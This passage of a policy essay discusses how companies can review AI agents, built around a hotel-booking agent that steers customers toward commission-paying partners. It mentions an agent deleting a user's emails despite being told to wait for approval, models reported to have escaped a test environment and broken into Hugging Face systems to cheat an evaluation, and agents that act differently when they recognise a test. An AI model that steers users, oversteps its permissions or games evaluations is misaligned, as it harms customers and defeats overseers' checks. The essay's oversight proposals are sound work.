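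A deployer will usually need at least two of these benchmarks. For the hotel agent, the best matching offer and the double run cover most of what matters, and a small human sample covers requests that the rules cannot capture. The company should choose its benchmarks before the quarter starts and keep them for several quarters. If it chose afterwards, it would be tempted to pick the ones that made the agent look best.

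### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues use almost the same example, a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. Their duty of loyalty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. It would include four obligations:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
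2. Do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. Use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to something else.
4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive fields such as finance.

According to the paper, courts are unlikely to find the duty in existing agency law, so Congress would have to create it. The duty would apply only to tasks the user has delegated. It would start in fields that already have such duties, such as healthcare and finance, and probably wouldn't cover hotel bookings at first.

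The second obligation is the important one. Salvi and colleagues found that warning people and labelling the sponsored books only reduced the share who chose them from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Genasci Smith and colleagues also accept that disclosure does not solve the underlying problem.

The brief lacks a routine way to detect disloyalty. It would require firms to report serious incidents, but nobody would notice a $6 difference spread over thousands of bookings. A quarterly comparison could find it, so the review could be used to check whether an agent meets the brief's standard of loyalty.

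Others have suggested different ways to check agents. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, an essay by two law professors, recommends standard labels that show which sources a shopping agent consults and whether it favours affiliated sellers, and outside auditors to verify the labels. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, is working with Stanford on principles for loyal agents, one of which is to judge agents by measurable results for consumers (Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit*).

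### Reauthorisation after a change

Quarterly reviews suit stock-trading venues better than software that can change overnight. Han argues that a financial firm should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the evidence the firm keeps changes materially. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the loan threshold.

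It is hard to decide which changes are material enough to need a full review. If every change to a prompt required one, firms would either stop improving their agents or stop taking the reviews seriously. A short fixed test could sort the changes. For example, the travel company might run each new version on the same 2,000 saved requests and do a full review only if the results changed by more than a set amount. A new tool or supplier would also need live checks, because the saved results cannot show how the new connection behaves.

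Han distinguishes four levels of authority: assisting, recommending, acting with approval and acting alone. After a doubtful update, the hotel agent could go back from acting alone to asking for approval before each booking until the new version had passed.

A new commission contract should also trigger a review, even if the software hasn't changed, because it changes what the company gains from a bad recommendation. Han's list does not include this.

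### Reviewing whole tasks

Suppose a customer asks for hotels in three cities. Each booking is the cheapest match, but the agent pays for a non-refundable room in Porto before checking the trains there, which are all full. A reviewer who checked the bookings one at a time would pass all three.

CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an essay on a blog for investment professionals, describes the same problem in a portfolio. No single trade breaks a limit, but together they gradually concentrate too much money in one kind of risk. The essay recommends moving oversight "from trades to trajectories", with an investment committee regularly reviewing how often the agent works close to its limits, when people have overruled it, and how its behaviour changes with the market.

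Another reason to look at sequences is that an early mistake can push an agent off course and later errors then build on it, according to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit cited in PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. For the travel company, the unit of review should therefore be the customer's whole request, from the first message to the final confirmation.

The CFA Institute essay also warns about "governance drift", in which a firm gradually gives a system more freedom without adding oversight. For example, someone might widen a limit to avoid interruptions, and nobody narrows it again. The hotel agent's reviewers should list every permission it has gained since the last review and ask who approved each one.

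### When a review comes too late

A quarterly review would find the $43,200 only after customers had paid it. That delay is tolerable for a loss of about $15 per diverted booking, which the company can refund, but a quarterly review would come too late to help with irreversible harm.

In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that an agent had deleted emails from the researcher's inbox, despite instructions to suggest deletions and wait for approval. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite this as an example of an agent exceeding its user's wishes. It also shows that an instruction to an agent is a weak limit. An email system that did not delete anything without separate confirmation from the owner would be a stronger one.

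Spending limits can work the same way. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* describes how a shopper and a retailer could agree on a maximum that the shopper's agent can spend. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, the shopper might be able to reverse a purchase if the retailer failed to enforce that limit.

Prior limits are also the best protection against rare disasters, which even a large sample will usually miss. If the hotel agent tried to reserve 400 rooms instead of 4 once in 100,000 bookings, a cap on the number of rooms would stop it every time. Reviewers can still count how often the agent hits the cap. A rise from 5 blocked attempts in one quarter to 40 in the next would be a useful warning, even though no customer had lost anything.

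Human approval makes sense for actions that are large or hard to reverse, as long as there are few enough for people to read them properly. Reviewing the company's 3,000 large-group bookings a quarter would take 250 hours at five minutes each, or about half of one employee's time. If every booking needed approval, people would probably start approving them without reading them.

### Would the agent behave differently in a test?

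An agent that recognises a test might behave better than usual or attack the test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

Best-execution style reviews are less exposed to this problem than laboratory tests because most of their evidence comes from real work. The double run is still a test, but the company can check it by comparing the first run with live bookings. In the example, the agent chose partners for 400 of 2,000 replayed requests, or 20%, the same share as in real use. If the share in the replay had been only 12%, the company should not have trusted the result.

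That check would not catch an agent that behaved normally in the first run but noticed something odd about the second. A live trial would be safer because the agent would have no artificial test to recognise. The company could hide the commission from the agent in a random 5% of real requests, about 2,400 a quarter. If partners' share of the bookings fell from 20% to 14% in that group, the difference would be roughly eight times what chance typically produces. Customers in the trial would probably also get better prices.

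### Small deployers

The hotel review is not very expensive for a large company. Two people can each read 300 bookings in a combined 50 hours or so, and 4,000 replays would cost $800 at an assumed 20 cents each. But a small agency with 2,000 bookings a quarter needs roughly as many checks, so its cost per booking would be 30 times as high.

A partial solution is to copy the small brokers that rely on an executing firm's review. An agent's vendor could pool results from hundreds of travel agencies and share them in a report, separated by type of task. Each agency would read the report and, because the vendor has an interest in a good result, recheck a few dozen of its own bookings.

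Pooling would not work for conflicts of interest. If the agency has its own deal with a local hotel, it cannot tell from the vendor's figures how that deal affects the agent's choices. The simplest option for a small firm is to keep information about such deals from the agent. Otherwise, it should check every booking at that hotel, and there should not be many.

### Liability for individual errors

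The most worrying objection is that the review could protect the deployer more than the customer. A company might show a court a year of quarterly reports as evidence that it had been careful, and a customer left with a non-refundable room would have trouble proving otherwise. Krawiec's work on compliance programmes gives good reason to expect companies to buy the cheapest review that provides this protection.

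The law can avoid much of this by treating compensation separately from fines. If the log shows that a customer approved a room with free cancellation and the agent booked one without it, the company should pay the customer, however well it reviewed the agent's work. The review record should matter only when a regulator decides whether to fine the company for neglect, and how much.

Compulsory compensation gives the company another reason not to look for faults, so the penalty for skipping or rigging the review has to exceed what the company would save by doing so. In the hotel example, an honest review costs the company $28,800 a quarter in lost commission, before any refunds. A $100,000 fine would not be enough if the regulator caught only one offender in ten.

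Liability cannot replace the review either. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would do much about disloyal agents, because users do not see that they are being steered and each loses very little. In the hotel example, even the company could not be certain which of the 9,600 partner bookings the commission had changed, but it could still refund the difference on every partner booking that cost more than an equally good match.

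The law on who pays for an agent's mistakes is far from settled. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reports that Courtney Robinson, an executive at the financial data company Akoya, called this one of many big unsolved questions holding back shopping by agents. In April 2026 American Express launched purchase protection for transactions made by agents, the first from a card scheme according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Such protection could help a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing, but a customer who paid $15 too much for a good room would first have to notice the overpayment.
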